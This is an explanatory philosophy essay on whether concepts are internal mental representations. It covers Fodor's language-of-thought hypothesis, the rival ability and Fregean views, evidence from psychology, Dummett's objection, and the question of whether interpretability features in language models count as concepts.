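# Must concepts be internal mental representations? The language of thought, Dummett's objection, and concepts in neural networks

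## What are concepts and mental representations?

Concepts are the building blocks of thoughts. A person who thinks that whales are mammals uses a concept of whales and a concept of mammals, and she can reuse them to think that whales sing or that bats are mammals. Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals, so WHALE is the concept and "whale" is the English word. Psychologists appeal to concepts to explain how people sort things, draw inferences, remember and learn. Hardly anyone disputes this much, according to *Concepts* (2005), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article by the philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, but there is disagreement about what sort of thing a concept is.

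An old tradition holds that concepts are internal mental representations. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this view its best-known modern form in 1975, when he argued that people think in an inner language. On his account, having the concept WHALE means having a word in that language that stands for whales. The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett thought that such a word explains nothing without an account of what makes it stand for whales. The debate has recently extended to artificial neural networks, because researchers have begun to name what they find inside them after concepts.

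### Three answers

Suppose a woman thinks that whales are mammals. She can tell a whale from a shark fairly reliably, and if she hears that an animal is a whale, she will conclude that it is a mammal. Something happens in her brain when she thinks of whales. Her neighbour can also think the same thing, that whales are mammals. Each of the standard accounts of what it is to have the concept WHALE takes one of these facts as basic.

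A mental representation is an internal state or item that has content, meaning that it is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. According to the representational theory of mind, believing, wanting and thinking are relations to such items. In *The Ontology of Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2007) call the matching view of concepts the Psychological View. It holds that concepts are mental representations and are constituents of beliefs and desires. On this view, a woman's belief that whales are mammals is a structured thing inside her, with one part that stands for whales and another that stands for mammals. It is a belief rather than a hope because of the role it plays in her thinking and acting. Locke and Hume already held something like this view, though they often took the inner items to be mental images. Fodor's language-of-thought hypothesis replaces the images with Mentalese,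 a system with subjects, predicates and logical devices, in which the content of a sentence depends on the contents of its words and their arrangement. Most cognitive scientists take some version of the representational view for granted, largely because it could explain how a finite brain can think an unlimited number of thoughts.

Dummett, Anthony Kenny and others hold that a concept is an ability, or a cluster of abilities, such as telling whales from other animals and drawing the right conclusions about them. In *Metaphysics of concepts*, Bulov (2023) argues that the concept DOG includes abilities to distinguish dogs from other things, to use the word "dog" and to relate dogs to puppies and hounds, together with a further ability that coordinates the rest. Something in the brain must make these abilities possible, but Bulov holds that the neural machinery only carries the concept.

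The remaining answer starts from the fact that two people can share a thought. If they both believe that whales are mammals, there seems to be one thing that they both believe. The German logician Gottlob Frege held that this thing is an abstract object which, like a number, has no location and does not depend on anyone thinking of it. Philosophers now call it a proposition. On what Margolis and Laurence call the Semantic View, concepts are the constituents of propositions and are Fregean senses, or ways of presenting a thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name one man but present him differently, so someone can accept a statement about Orwell and reject the same statement about Blair.

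Castellano (2018), in *Concepts*, gives another answer, that concepts are rules. Some positions combine elements of more than one answer. Ruth Millikan describes concepts as abilities to produce and use representations, and Margolis and Laurence (2019), in *Notes to Concepts*, report that they first listed her under the ability view but later reconsidered. In their 2007 paper, they construct a Mixed View, on which concepts are mental representations that we classify by the senses they express. They find this view coherent but reject it because they doubt that senses do what Frege wanted them to do.

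### Some distinctions

A representation's content is what it is about, and its vehicle is the physical thing that does the representing. The word "whale" has the same content written in ink and spoken aloud, but the vehicles differ. Unlike content, a vehicle has a place, a size and causes. A representation is accurate or inaccurate because of its content. In a brain the vehicle is presumably some pattern of neural activity. Part of the appeal of the representational theory is that a thought can have physical effects through its vehicle and make sense because of its content. A computer adds correctly because its makers designed its physical changes to fit what the symbols mean, and thinking might work in a similar way.

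A second distinction is between types and tokens. If the word "whale" appears twice on a page, there are two tokens of one type. Much of the dispute over where concepts are depends on this distinction. Frege objected to putting concepts in the mind because two people can share a concept but not what is in their minds. Christopher Peacocke, who defends a modern version of Frege's view, added that there may be concepts nobody will ever acquire, perhaps because the sun will expand and end human life first, while a mental representation in nobody's mind is a contradiction. Margolis and Laurence answer both objections by appealing to types. Two people share a concept when each has a token of the same type of representation, just as they can both utter the same sentence, and a concept that nobody ever acquires is a type without tokens.

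Glock (2009), in *Concepts*, replies that this concedes Frege's point. People can share the types but not the tokens, and only the tokens are in their heads, since types are abstract. Anyone who says that concepts are both shareable and in the head has therefore switched between two senses of the word. This looks right as a point about what we may call a concept, but it weakens the representational theory less than one might expect. Its defenders can still say that to have WHALE is to have a token of a certain type, and that the tokens, not the types, have the causal effects. Glock allows this and denies only that the tokens are the concepts.

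His reply depends on distinguishing a concept from having that concept. In the same way, many people can know the same song, each with different neurons, and it would be odd to say that the song is in any of their brains. Still, what one says about concepts limits what one can say about having them. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an old worry that if concepts are abstract objects outside space and time, it is hard to see how a creature with a brain could grasp one. On the ability view, there is almost no difference between a concept and having it, since having the concept just is being able to do the relevant things.

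### Four claims in one question

The question whether concepts must be internal mental representations runs together four claims:

- The *identity claim*: concepts are mental representations.
- The *necessity claim*: nothing has a concept unless it has an internal representation of the right kind.
- The *sufficiency claim*: having an internal representation of the right kind is enough for having the concept.
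- The *format claim*: the representations that concepts require must be language-like.

The identity claim more or less implies the necessity claim. If WHALE is a type of representation, then having the concept presumably means having a token of that type. But the necessity claim does not imply the identity claim. Glock holds that a concept is what a sign expresses. The English "city" and the French "ville" are different signs for one concept, and an inner sign would also express a concept rather than be one. Yet he allows that conceptual thought might require inner signs. Peacocke's view is similar. He is willing to suppose that having a concept requires an underlying state that involves a mental representation, but he does not identify the representation with the concept.

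Critics of the representational theory often use an example from Daniel Dennett to argue against the claim that concepts must be mental representations. Someone who watches a chess program may find it natural to say that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The programmers know that nothing in the program represents that rule. The tendency results from many other things the program does. The example is a good argument against the idea that every belief has its own inner sentence, but a weaker one against the claim about concepts, because the program very probably does contain something that stands for its queen. A counterexample to that claim would be a thinker who has the concept QUEEN but no internal representation of queens.

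Whether an internal representation "of the right kind" is sufficient for having a concept depends on what counts as the right kind. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, so something in them sorts the sounds into categories. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that this doesn't mean they can use a representation of /r/ in deliberate thinking, or that they have such a representation at all. A child who hears the difference may never have had a thought about the sound /r/. So if concepts are what we deliberate with, an internal state that responds to a category is not enough for a concept of it. Many theorists add that a thinker must be able to combine a concept freely with her other concepts.

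One can also accept the identity claim without the format claim. The same encyclopedia defines concepts as mental representations and treats the language of thought as one prominent version of this view; a follower of Hume would have taken the representations to be images. Margolis and Laurence connect the two claims more closely. They are inclined to say that there would be no concepts if psychologists managed to explain thought with representations that have no reusable parts, so that the thought that birds fly and the thought that birds eat had no component in common. But they see strong reasons to think psychologists will never manage this.

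### Is it only a dispute about a word?

We could use a separate term for each candidate, with concept₁ for the mental representation, concept₂ for the ability and concept₃ for the sense, and perhaps nothing would remain to argue about. "Concept" is a term of art that people have used for a variety of projects, as an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2006) noted, and splitting the word sometimes helps. Psychologists often use "concept" to mean the body of information a person has about whales, while many philosophers use it to mean the representation that gives access to that information. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, insists on keeping the two apart, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the body of information a "conception". Two people can then have very different conceptions of whales and still both be thinking about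 whales.

Margolis and Laurence doubt that the larger dispute can be dissolved by giving each side's notion of a concept its own label. First, the people in the dispute do not treat it as verbal. In opposing inner symbols, Dummett was opposing a whole way of explaining the mind, and Fodor thought that ruling out such explanations in advance put improper limits on a science. Second, any dispute could be relabelled in the same way. One could call what consequentialists mean by goodness good₁ and what their opponents mean good₂, or call humans with primate ancestors human₁ and the humans that creationists believe in human₂. The disagreements about morality and evolution would survive, since one could still ask which of the things so labelled exist and which of them we need.

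This second argument shows that relabelling is so easy that it cannot prove a dispute verbal. It does not show that this dispute is substantive, and some of it may not be. Peacocke calls the representational notion "entirely legitimate" and objects only that it is not quite the notion of a concept, which sounds much like a disagreement about how to use the word. Glock would disagree, because he says that Fodor did not merely want a notion of his own but also rejected the rival one and claimed that things in the head could meet the demand that concepts be shareable. Even so, the identity claim is the one most open to the charge of being merely verbal. Relabelling does not affect the other claims. For example, the question of whether a creature could think about whales with nothing inside it that stands for whales has an answer that does not depend on what we call a concept.

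### Neural networks and language models

An artificial neural network is a calculation carried out by units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁, x₂, … from the layer before, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and an offset b, and applies a simple fixed function f to the total. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Training sets the weights w and the offset. A layer's *activation vector* is the list of numbers that gives its state at one moment. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) is right that the mathematical description of such systems is basically straightforward. It is still hard to say what billions of weights do together.

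A large language model is a network of this kind that predicts how a text continues. It takes in the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the example "The best pet is a", where "dog" and "cat" should both get high probabilities. During training, a program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers then train the model further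 to answer as a helpful assistant. No one writes in a symbol for whales. But a model that detects that a passage is about whales, in whatever words or language, will predict the next token better than one that doesn't, so training favours weights that detect such things.

The question of whether concepts must be internal representations also arises for neural networks. Researchers search a network's activation vectors for *features*, which are directions or other patterns that respond to some property of the input, and name them after what they respond to. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet and described them as a "rough conceptual map" of the model's internal states. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues computed vectors for 171 emotion words in a later Claude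 model and called them representations of emotion concepts. Beckmann and Queloz argue that features play a role in models similar to the role concepts play in people, because they bring many different descriptions of a thing under one representation.

Other writers are more cautious. According to *From Found to Designed* (2026), the features that researchers recover from neural networks fall far short of human concepts, which have more structure and combine more readily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the more basic warning that a mapping between a model's internal states and some state of the world does not show that the model represents that state. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, denying that a model's "and" expresses the concept of conjunction, even if the model uses the word according to the rules of logic,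 because nothing it joins with "and" expresses a proposition.

Suppose researchers find a direction in a network that is active whenever the text is about whales, and they label it "whale". A defender of the sufficiency claim would ask whether the direction is the right kind of representation, and what makes it represent whales rather than large sea animals or the word "whale". On the ability view, the label matters much less than what the model can do in general when dealing with whales, and the direction is at most part of the mechanism behind those abilities.

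## Why suppose that people think in inner symbols?

Fodor argued for inner symbols indirectly, without claiming to have observed any in the brain. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that the best scientific theories of perceiving, deciding and understanding speech assume an inner language, and that this is a good reason to believe that one exists. He and others later added arguments from the structure of thought. How far these arguments support the view that concepts must be mental representations depends on exactly what the theory claims.

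### Beliefs as relations to symbols

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states the representational theory for belief as follows:

A person X believes that p if and only if X believes* some mental representation S, and S means that p.

The starred word stands for a relation to the symbol itself. To believe* S is to have S play the role of a belief, which means roughly that one reasons from S and that S combines with one's desires to produce action. Philosophers often say that S is then in the person's "belief box", a placeholder term for whatever role psychologists eventually discover. There is a similar relation for each of the other attitudes. If Mary believes that there is orange juice in the refrigerator and wants some, she has one symbol in her belief box and another in her desire box, and together they cause her to go to the kitchen. On this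 theory, thinking is a causal sequence of tokens of such symbols. When Mary draws a conclusion, her tokens of the premises cause a token of the conclusion.

An older view treats belief as a relation between a person and a proposition. The language of thought hypothesis adds a symbol in the person's brain, which Aydede, in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, counts as an advantage. It is puzzling how a proposition, an abstract object, could affect a physical organism, but a symbol in the brain can affect other things in the brain. This helps only if something gives the symbol its meaning, and the theory so far does not explain what does.

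Fodor knew that the biconditional is false if taken literally. You believed a minute ago that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but you probably had no symbol with that meaning in your head. He therefore restricted the claim to beliefs and desires that play a causal role in a person's thinking, with the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation".

In his review of Fodor's book, Dennett describes a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early" although nothing in it represents that rule. The program looks like a counterexample even to the restricted claim, because the description is useful. An opponent who believes this description can count on chasing the queen around the board.

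Fodor replied that we should distinguish a system's representations from the rules it follows in handling them. The chess program represents positions on the board, and perhaps some of the rules for moving pieces, but it never consults a rule about getting the queen out early. People also follow rules of inference they have never formulated. They could hardly do otherwise, since someone who had to consult a representation of every rule before applying it would need a further rule for applying that one. The theory requires a rule to be explicitly represented only when consulting it is a step in the thinking, as when a beginner reminds herself not to bring her queen out too soon.

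The reply works, but the theory no longer covers the designer's use of "thinks", which was an ordinary one. Fodor could accept this, because he was looking for states that resemble everyday beliefs closely enough for a science of the mind, and he did not expect them to match everything we call a belief. The reply also amounts to conceding that even a thinker who has inner symbols must be able to do things with them. Someone who has the concept AND, for example, must be ready to infer "p" from "p and q", and by Fodor's own account nothing in her has to represent that rule.

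### Concepts as inner words

The language-of-thought hypothesis adds that these representations are compositional, so that the meaning of the whole depends on its parts and their arrangement. Fodor understood "parts" strictly: if someone intends to wash up and go to bed, part of the symbol in her intention box is a token of the same type as the symbol that would be there if she intended only to wash up. Frege and Russell had already held that propositions have structure. Fodor claimed that the mental state has structure too, although an unstructured state could in principle have expressed a structured proposition. Most defenders also hold that Mentalese has counterparts of "and", "or", "not", "if", "some" and "all".

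For Fodor, a concept is a Mentalese word together with its denotation, the things it stands for. A person has the concept CAT only if she has a Mentalese word that denotes cats. A word that denoted nothing would not be a concept of cats, but denotation alone would not distinguish enough concepts. For example, a reader may have two Mentalese words for the same man, one for George Orwell and one for Eric Blair, and so fail to put together what she knows under each. Fodor could explain this by the difference between the two words, whereas Frege appealed to a difference in sense.

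Gifford (2016), in *Structuring Thought*, defends atomism, the view that these inner words have no parts, but notes that psychologists mostly prefer theories on which concepts do have structure. Psychologists have proposed that a concept is a set of typical features, a collection of remembered examples, or a small theory. If the concept WATER were a small theory, it might include the information that water is wet. An atomist would count that information as part of a person's conception of water, not as part of the concept.

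Fodor also concluded that nobody learns concepts, which many people found preposterous. He assumed that learning a concept would mean testing a hypothesis about it. To learn a concept that applies to whatever is green or triangular, a child would have to consider the hypothesis that it applies to those things. But then she would already be thinking of things as green or triangular, which is what she was supposed to be learning to do. Fodor accepted that people acquire the concept of a carburettor through experience, but he denied that this process is learning. The usual reply is that there are ways of learning other than testing hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument makes no use of inner symbols, so if it works, it is a problem for everyone who believes that people have concepts.

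### Arguments from the structure of thought

A person can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter, or to John's daughter's daughter, or to John's daughter's daughter's daughter. Memory and patience soon run out, but there seems to be no longest thought of this kind. Philosophers call this the *productivity* of thought. A compositional system of symbols explains it easily, because a finite stock of words and a rule that applies to its own results can generate infinitely many sentences.

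The argument does not depend on an ability to think infinitely many thoughts. Critics reply that this unlimited ability may be an idealisation that needs no explanation, since no one ever has infinitely many thoughts, but a small vocabulary is enough to make the argument. With ten names and five verbs one can form 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 simple sentences like "John loves Mary", counting those in which the same name occurs twice. An eleventh name brings the total to 605. Someone who meets one new person can at once have 105 new thoughts, and presumably did not acquire them one at a time.

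The argument from *systematicity* does not use an idealisation. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, even if she cannot think that 56 + 138 = 194. If thinking that John loves Mary involves inner words for John, Mary and loving, then she already has the words for the second thought and only has to rearrange them. If believing-that-Brutus-killed-Caesar were instead a single state without parts, then, as Aydede notes, the name "Brutus" would appear in descriptions of two different beliefs only by accident, much as "cat" appears in "catalogue".

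Some critics, including Dennett, think Fodor exaggerated how systematic thought is. Others explain systematicity without inner sentences. The philosopher Andy Clark, for example, traces it to how we ascribe thoughts. Perhaps we would not say that a creature thinks that John loves Mary unless it could think a range of related things. Even if that is true, it seems to leave the main question open, because something about the creature must still explain how it can think those related things. In 1988 Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used the argument from systematicity against neural networks as models of the mind.

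Productivity and systematicity both support the necessity claim, at least for thinkers like us. If a person can combine WHALE with indefinitely many other concepts, it is reasonable to think that something in her stands for whales and occurs in all those thoughts. The two features give much less support to the format claim, because things other than sentences, such as maps, also have reusable parts. Swapping the church and the pond on a map produces a different map.

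Fodor's argument from *inference* depends more heavily on language-like structure. Someone who can infer "p" from "p and q" can do so whatever p and q are. She can infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and it is raining", and "whales sing" from "whales sing and bats fly". If each premise is a Mentalese sentence made of two sentences joined by a symbol for "and", a single mechanical operation can perform all these inferences by detaching the sentence on the left. This operation will never lead from a truth to a falsehood.

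This argument also assumes that thinking is computation over symbols. Logicians had shown how to state rules of inference purely in terms of the shapes of sentences, and Alan Turing had described a machine that could follow such rules. Fodor combined these ideas to explain how a physical thing could be rational. Because the operation needs a sentence with a detachable part, the argument supports the format claim, but only for thoughts that enter into logical inferences.

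An obvious worry is that if the machinery responds only to shapes, then meanings have no effects. Yet where I walk seems to depend on whether my intention concerns the grocery store or the post office. Some defenders of inner symbols therefore say that computation can be sensitive to meaning as well as to shape, just as a baseball's momentum helps to break a window even though the window does not represent momentum. They can keep the argument from inference, because one operation on a common structure would still explain why the same inference works for every p and q.

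None of these arguments establishes the identity claim, since Peacocke could accept them all and say that they concern the states that underlie having a concept. They do not support the sufficiency claim either, because they concern what a thinker needs and leave open whether that is enough.

### Evidence from psychology

Fodor's original argument appealed to what psychologists postulate, so it has to keep up with psychology. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, brought it up to date in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published their article with some thirty commentaries and a reply. They do not share Fodor's view that nobody learns concepts. Nor do they rest their case on productivity and systematicity. They describe six properties that make a system of representation language-like:

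- *Discrete constituents*: one can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest alone, whereas in a picture the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
- *Role-filler independence*: the symbol for John is the same whether he loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.
- *Predicate–argument structure*: a predicate applies to a subject to make something true or false, as in "John smokes".
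- *Logical operators*: there are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- *Inferential promiscuity*: the representations are available for inference automatically and without the help of a natural language.
- *Abstract content*: a symbol can stand for bottles without specifying any shape or colour.

A system could lack some of these properties and still be a language of thought, but the hypothesis predicts that they tend to occur together, which would otherwise be surprising. The search for them focused mainly on vision, infants, other animals and snap judgements, where one would least expect inner sentences.

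Their evidence from vision concerns "object files", the temporary records we use to track things as they move. People can follow a moving object even when they have lost track of its colour and shape. They can forget whether a book was open while remembering its colour, and they sometimes attribute a remembered feature to the wrong object. We would expect this if the record has separate symbols for the object and for each of its features. The records also seem to contain abstract categories. If people see a picture of an apple on a moving object, they respond faster to the word "apple" when it appears on that same object. "Bread" does not speed up responses to "butter" in this way, so association alone does not explain the effect.

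Other experiments test whether creatures without language can reason logically. An experimenter hides a treat in one of two cups and then shows that one cup is empty. Many animals choose the other cup. They may have reasoned "A or B, not A, therefore B", or they may only have thought "maybe A" and "maybe B" and then dropped the first thought. To distinguish these explanations, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey used two pairs of cups, with one reward in each pair. When one cup turns out to be empty, its partner must contain a reward, while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance. Children of two and a half pass the two-cup test but fail the four-cup test, which children begin to pass at about three. An African grey parrot called Griffin chose correctly on nearly every trial of a modified version, where guessing would have succeeded a third of the time, and did better than five-year-olds.

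Adults seem to respond to logical form even when they are trying to ignore it. People take longer to reject "penguins fly" as false when it follows from the premises, such as "all birds fly" and "penguins are birds", than when it doesn't, even if their only task is to judge whether it is believable. In a study by Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham, participants read that if they saw a green circle they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, that he was malicious. Their automatic reactions to him depended on which shape appeared, whereas those reactions should have been neutral if participants had merely associated his name with both words. Mistakes followed a logical pattern too. Participants prone to the fallacy of inferring "p" from "if p then q" and "q" changed their automatic attitudes in line with it, and the others did not.

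### What the commentators disputed

Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, argues that all this supports only the weaker of two hypotheses, that thought involves representations structured like sentences. He accepts that hypothesis. Fodor's stronger hypothesis was that the mind computes over these representations, so that its basic symbols are the basic units of its computations. A language model, however, represents a word as a long list of numbers and computes on those numbers, few of which mean anything individually. Such a system could have a distinct representation for each word without working as Fodor supposed.

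Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that much of their evidence is about how people use inner sentences while they reason, and that putting sentences together or drawing conclusions from them is already computation, whatever finer processes underlie it. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show that the symbols are the smallest units of the computation, which Chalmers denies. But the weaker hypothesis may be enough for the necessity claim, since it still implies that people who think about whales have something in them that stands for whales.

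The evidence from infants is less secure. In experiments by Fei Xu and Carey, a duck and a ball appeared in turn from behind a screen. Twelve-month-olds expected two objects behind it, but ten-month-olds did not. Xu infers in her commentary that language-like representations may come from learning words, since infants have heard a great many words by the end of their first year. The authors reply that four-month-olds can succeed at a similar task if someone first shows them what the objects are for, so the ten-month-olds may have failed because the task was difficult. They grant that the evidence is not decisive. Carey doubts that young children reason with "or" and suggests that they imagine one possibility at a time. If Xu or Carey is right, the format claim could still be true of adults, but it would be harder to argue that thought has this form before language.

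The philosopher Ned Block raises a different doubt about object files. He thinks perception uses picture-like representations and the sentence-like records belong to working memory. If he is right, this would matter a good deal for a theory of vision, but it would do little damage to a theory of concepts, because concepts are supposed to be what we think with.

Several commentators complained that the six properties are so loosely defined that one could find them almost anywhere. The authors reply that their evidence could have gone against them. Psychologists once believed that visual memory stores an object's features as a single unit, and if the features had turned out to be forgotten together, object files would have looked much less like sentences. This is a good answer for vision. But the authors admit that they do not know whether the six properties define a language of thought or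 are only symptoms of something deeper. Until someone settles this, it will be unclear whether a system with three of the properties has a language of thought.

Gary Lupyan objected that if logical symbols underlie much of our perception and reasoning, reasoning by rules should be easier for us than it is. The defenders he criticized attribute our reasoning errors to the way the mind stores and uses beliefs, not to the form of the beliefs. That could be right, but it makes their hypothesis harder to test, because successful reasoning then counts as evidence for inner logic while errors don't count against it.

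The experiments give some support to the format claim as a description of parts of human and animal minds. They cannot establish that every possible thinker needs such symbols, because people and parrots could have them while some other kind of thinker does not. They also do not show that having a symbol is enough for having a concept. Bumblebees can recognise by sight objects that they have only touched in the dark, which suggests that they represent shape in a way not tied to one sense. Whether a bee has the concept of a sphere depends on what else we require, such as the ability to combine that concept freely with others.

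### Maps and images

Even if thinking requires inner representations, some of them may be more like maps or pictures than sentences. In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way using an inner map. Most of his colleagues scorned the idea, but researchers now broadly agree that mammals navigate in something like this way. When people judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, they seem to mentally rotate one of them, which is hard to explain if they represent the drawings only in sentences. A few philosophers, including David Armstrong, have proposed that beliefs in general are map-like.

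This proposal struggles to explain logically complex thoughts. A map can show a bridge over the river, but it is hard to see how a map alone could convey that if the bridge is closed, we should either take the ferry or stay at home. Neither the negation of a map nor the disjunction of two maps is itself a map. This is a strong objection to the idea that all thought is map-like, but not to the idea that some of it is. Most cognitive scientists, including Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, accept that thought uses several formats, and Fodor himself suggested that images work alongside Mentalese.

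The format claim is therefore most plausible for concepts such as NOT and IF. It is less plausible for a concept of a place, which a thinker might represent as a position on an inner map. Even the thought that the place is not safe might not require an inner sentence, because we can at least imagine a mind that attaches a word-like symbol for "not" to a map that is not itself word-like.

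## What was Dummett's objection, and does it refute the theory?

Every argument for inner symbols assumes that the symbols stand for things. Mary's inner sentence, for example, makes her go to the refrigerator because it is about orange juice. In "What Do I Know When I Know a Language?" (1978), Dummett argued that we need to explain how symbols stand for things, and that we can explain what it is to understand a word only by describing how people use it. Dummett (2017), *Conocimiento práctico y conocimiento del lenguaje*, is a journal reprint of a slightly different version published in Spanish in 1978. Dummett (2009), *Que connaît-on lorsqu'on connaît un langage?*, is a French translation of the English text.

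### The argument step by step

Dummett's target was a picture of language that he attributed to philosophers before Frege. On this picture, people can have thoughts without any words, and they need language only because they are not telepathic. A speaker puts her thought into a code and the hearer decodes it, much as telephones turn a voice into a signal and back again. To understand one's first language is to know the code, which means associating the right concept with each word. Dummett argued against this roughly as follows:

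1. We can explain a person's understanding of a second language by saying that she can translate it into her first language, and that she understands her first language.
2. This explanation is not circular, because translating does not require understanding. A person, or a cleverly programmed computer, could in principle translate between two languages without understanding either.
3. The code picture explains her understanding of her first language on the same model. She associates its words with concepts, as she associates the words of the second language with those of the first.
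4. But it is unclear what associating a concept with a word could be. To associate a Spanish word with an English one is to say or write the English word when someone asks for a translation. Nobody can say or write a concept in this way.
5. If some inner representation stands between the word and the concept, we still have to ask what makes it a representation of that concept.
6. So associating a concept with a word must consist in being able to use the word in a certain way.

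One possible answer to the question in step 4 is that the concept comes to mind when a person hears the word. Dummett replied that "there is really no sense to speaking of a concept's coming into someone's mind" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A picture of a whale might come to mind, but it is also a picture of an animal and of something swimming, so we would have to ask what connects it with the concept WHALE.

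Dummett illustrated step 6 with the concept SQUARE. A person who has this concept must at least be able to tell square things from others, and we can credit her with that ability only if she treats them differently in suitable circumstances. One way to do this is to call them "square". If she uses the word correctly, she has already shown that she has the concept. Even if she could sort squares from other shapes before she learned to talk, her earlier grasp of the concept would not explain her understanding of the word. We would still have to say what connects the two, and Dummett thought that only her use of the word could connect them. He concluded that whether concepts come before language is irrelevant to explaining what it is to understand a language.

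Dummett also mentioned a simpler objection to the code picture, that many concepts seem impossible without language. Wittgenstein remarked that a dog can expect its master to come home but cannot expect him to come home next week, since nothing the dog does could show that it expects this. Frege doubted that dogs have the concept ONE. A dog certainly notices whether one dog or several are attacking it, but it probably doesn't see what being bitten by one larger dog and chasing one cat have in common. Dummett agreed with both, but he said it would be a serious mistake to take this for his main objection. Experiments in which parrots reason about cups therefore do not answer his main objection, because even if a parrot has concepts, we still need to know what having them consists in.

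The first five steps are hard to fault, but step 6 does not follow from them. Dummett rejects the idea that a concept arrives in the mind, and he points out that images and other inner representations do not answer his question. He then treats the use of words as the only explanation left. He does not consider that an inner item might stand for whales because of what regularly causes it, or because of how it came to be there. Such an explanation would not mention anyone's use of a word. Perhaps no such explanation works, but Dummett needs to give a reason to think so.

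Dummett's wording also needs a small change before it applies to Fodor. For Fodor, the concept WHALE is an inner word together with what it denotes, so the inner word is part of the concept rather than a representation of it. Fodor can also make sense of a concept's coming to mind without any image, since a token of the inner word can occur in someone's thinking. But we can still ask what makes the inner word denote whales, and Fodor needs an answer at least as much as the philosophers Dummett was criticising.

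### What Dummett meant by an ability

Dummett thought that the ability to use a word differs from a knack like swimming. He recalled a character in a P. G. Wodehouse novel who, when asked whether he can speak Spanish, replies that he doesn't know, because he has never tried. Someone who falls into the water may discover that he can swim, but someone who has never learned Spanish can't even try to speak it, because he doesn't know what speaking it would be.

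Dummett therefore thought that speakers have *implicit knowledge* of the principles of their language. Suppose a woman learned chess without hearing the rules, by being corrected whenever she made an illegal move. She may never have put the rules into words, but she would recognise them as correct if someone stated them. Dummett thought that a speaker's knowledge could not all be explicit. If understanding English consisted in being able to state a theory of what English words mean, a speaker would also have to understand the words used to state the theory, and that understanding would need explaining in turn.

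In the lecture, Dummett criticises the idea that using a language is a "purely practical ability". Heck (2006) points out in *Reason and Language* that this idea had been central to Dummett's earlier work and does not appear in his later work. So the lecture is not a defence of behaviourism. Dummett attributes knowledge to speakers and thinks it guides what they say. He insists only that they must be able to show this knowledge, partly by how they use words and partly by accepting a correct statement of the rules.

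### Frege, Wittgenstein and hidden processes

Dummett took his distrust of inner explanations from Frege, who opposed *psychologism*, the attempt to explain logic or meaning by describing what goes on in people's minds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett*, Frege held that a word has a meaning only in the context of a sentence. He therefore investigated number words by asking what fixes the senses of sentences that contain them, rather than by looking for something that happens in our heads when we think of a number. Dummett applied the same principle to language in general. We understand new sentences because we already know the words in them, but we explain what a word means by saying what it contributes to the sentences it can occur in. If this is right, we should not begin by pairing words with concepts one at a time.

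Dummett took from Wittgenstein the ideas that meaning is use and that understanding is not a mental process that accompanies our words. Suppose Dummett is walking down the street with his wife and suddenly stops and says that he has left the address at home. On this view, knowing English and saying those words is enough for him to have had that thought at that moment, and nothing else need have happened inside him.

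Frege also supplied an argument about communication. Anna can describe her headache to Ben but can't give it to him, whereas if she tells him that whales are mammals, he can have the very thought she has. Suppose that Ben's understanding her depends on a hidden process in her when she speaks and in him when he listens. Then it is only a hypothesis that he understands her. Dummett argued that if nobody could establish this hypothesis conclusively, it would be an act of faith that Anna and Ben mean the same by "whale", and thoughts would not really be communicable. If they could establish it, by asking Anna what she meant or observing how she uses the word at other times, it would amount to no more than the assumption that they speak the same language, which their shared use of the language would already show. Hidden processes may be the mechanism by which people come to attach senses to their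 words, and psychologists can study that mechanism, but on this view it is irrelevant to what it is for words to have those senses.

This argument requires too much certainty. Frege had complained that we can't compare two people's ideas exactly, "because we cannot have both ideas together in the same consciousness". Margolis and Laurence note that he was thinking of conscious mental images, which modern theories of representation do not require. Much of what we know about other people is neither conclusively established nor an act of faith. A doctor can have excellent grounds for believing that two patients have the same infection without ruling out every alternative. The infection also isn't redundant just because she diagnoses it from the symptoms. Similarly, Anna's use of "whale" could be good evidence about her inner symbols without being all there is to them.

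John McDowell makes a different criticism of Dummett, who wanted to describe the use of words without taking their meanings for granted. On Dummett's approach, "she said that whales are mammals" would not count as a basic description of what a speaker does. As Heck explains in *Use and Meaning*, McDowell thinks this restriction rests on a flawed account of how we know what other people mean. If McDowell is right, we do not need to reconstruct Anna's meaning from her observable behaviour, and it is less clear that inner symbols would put it out of reach.

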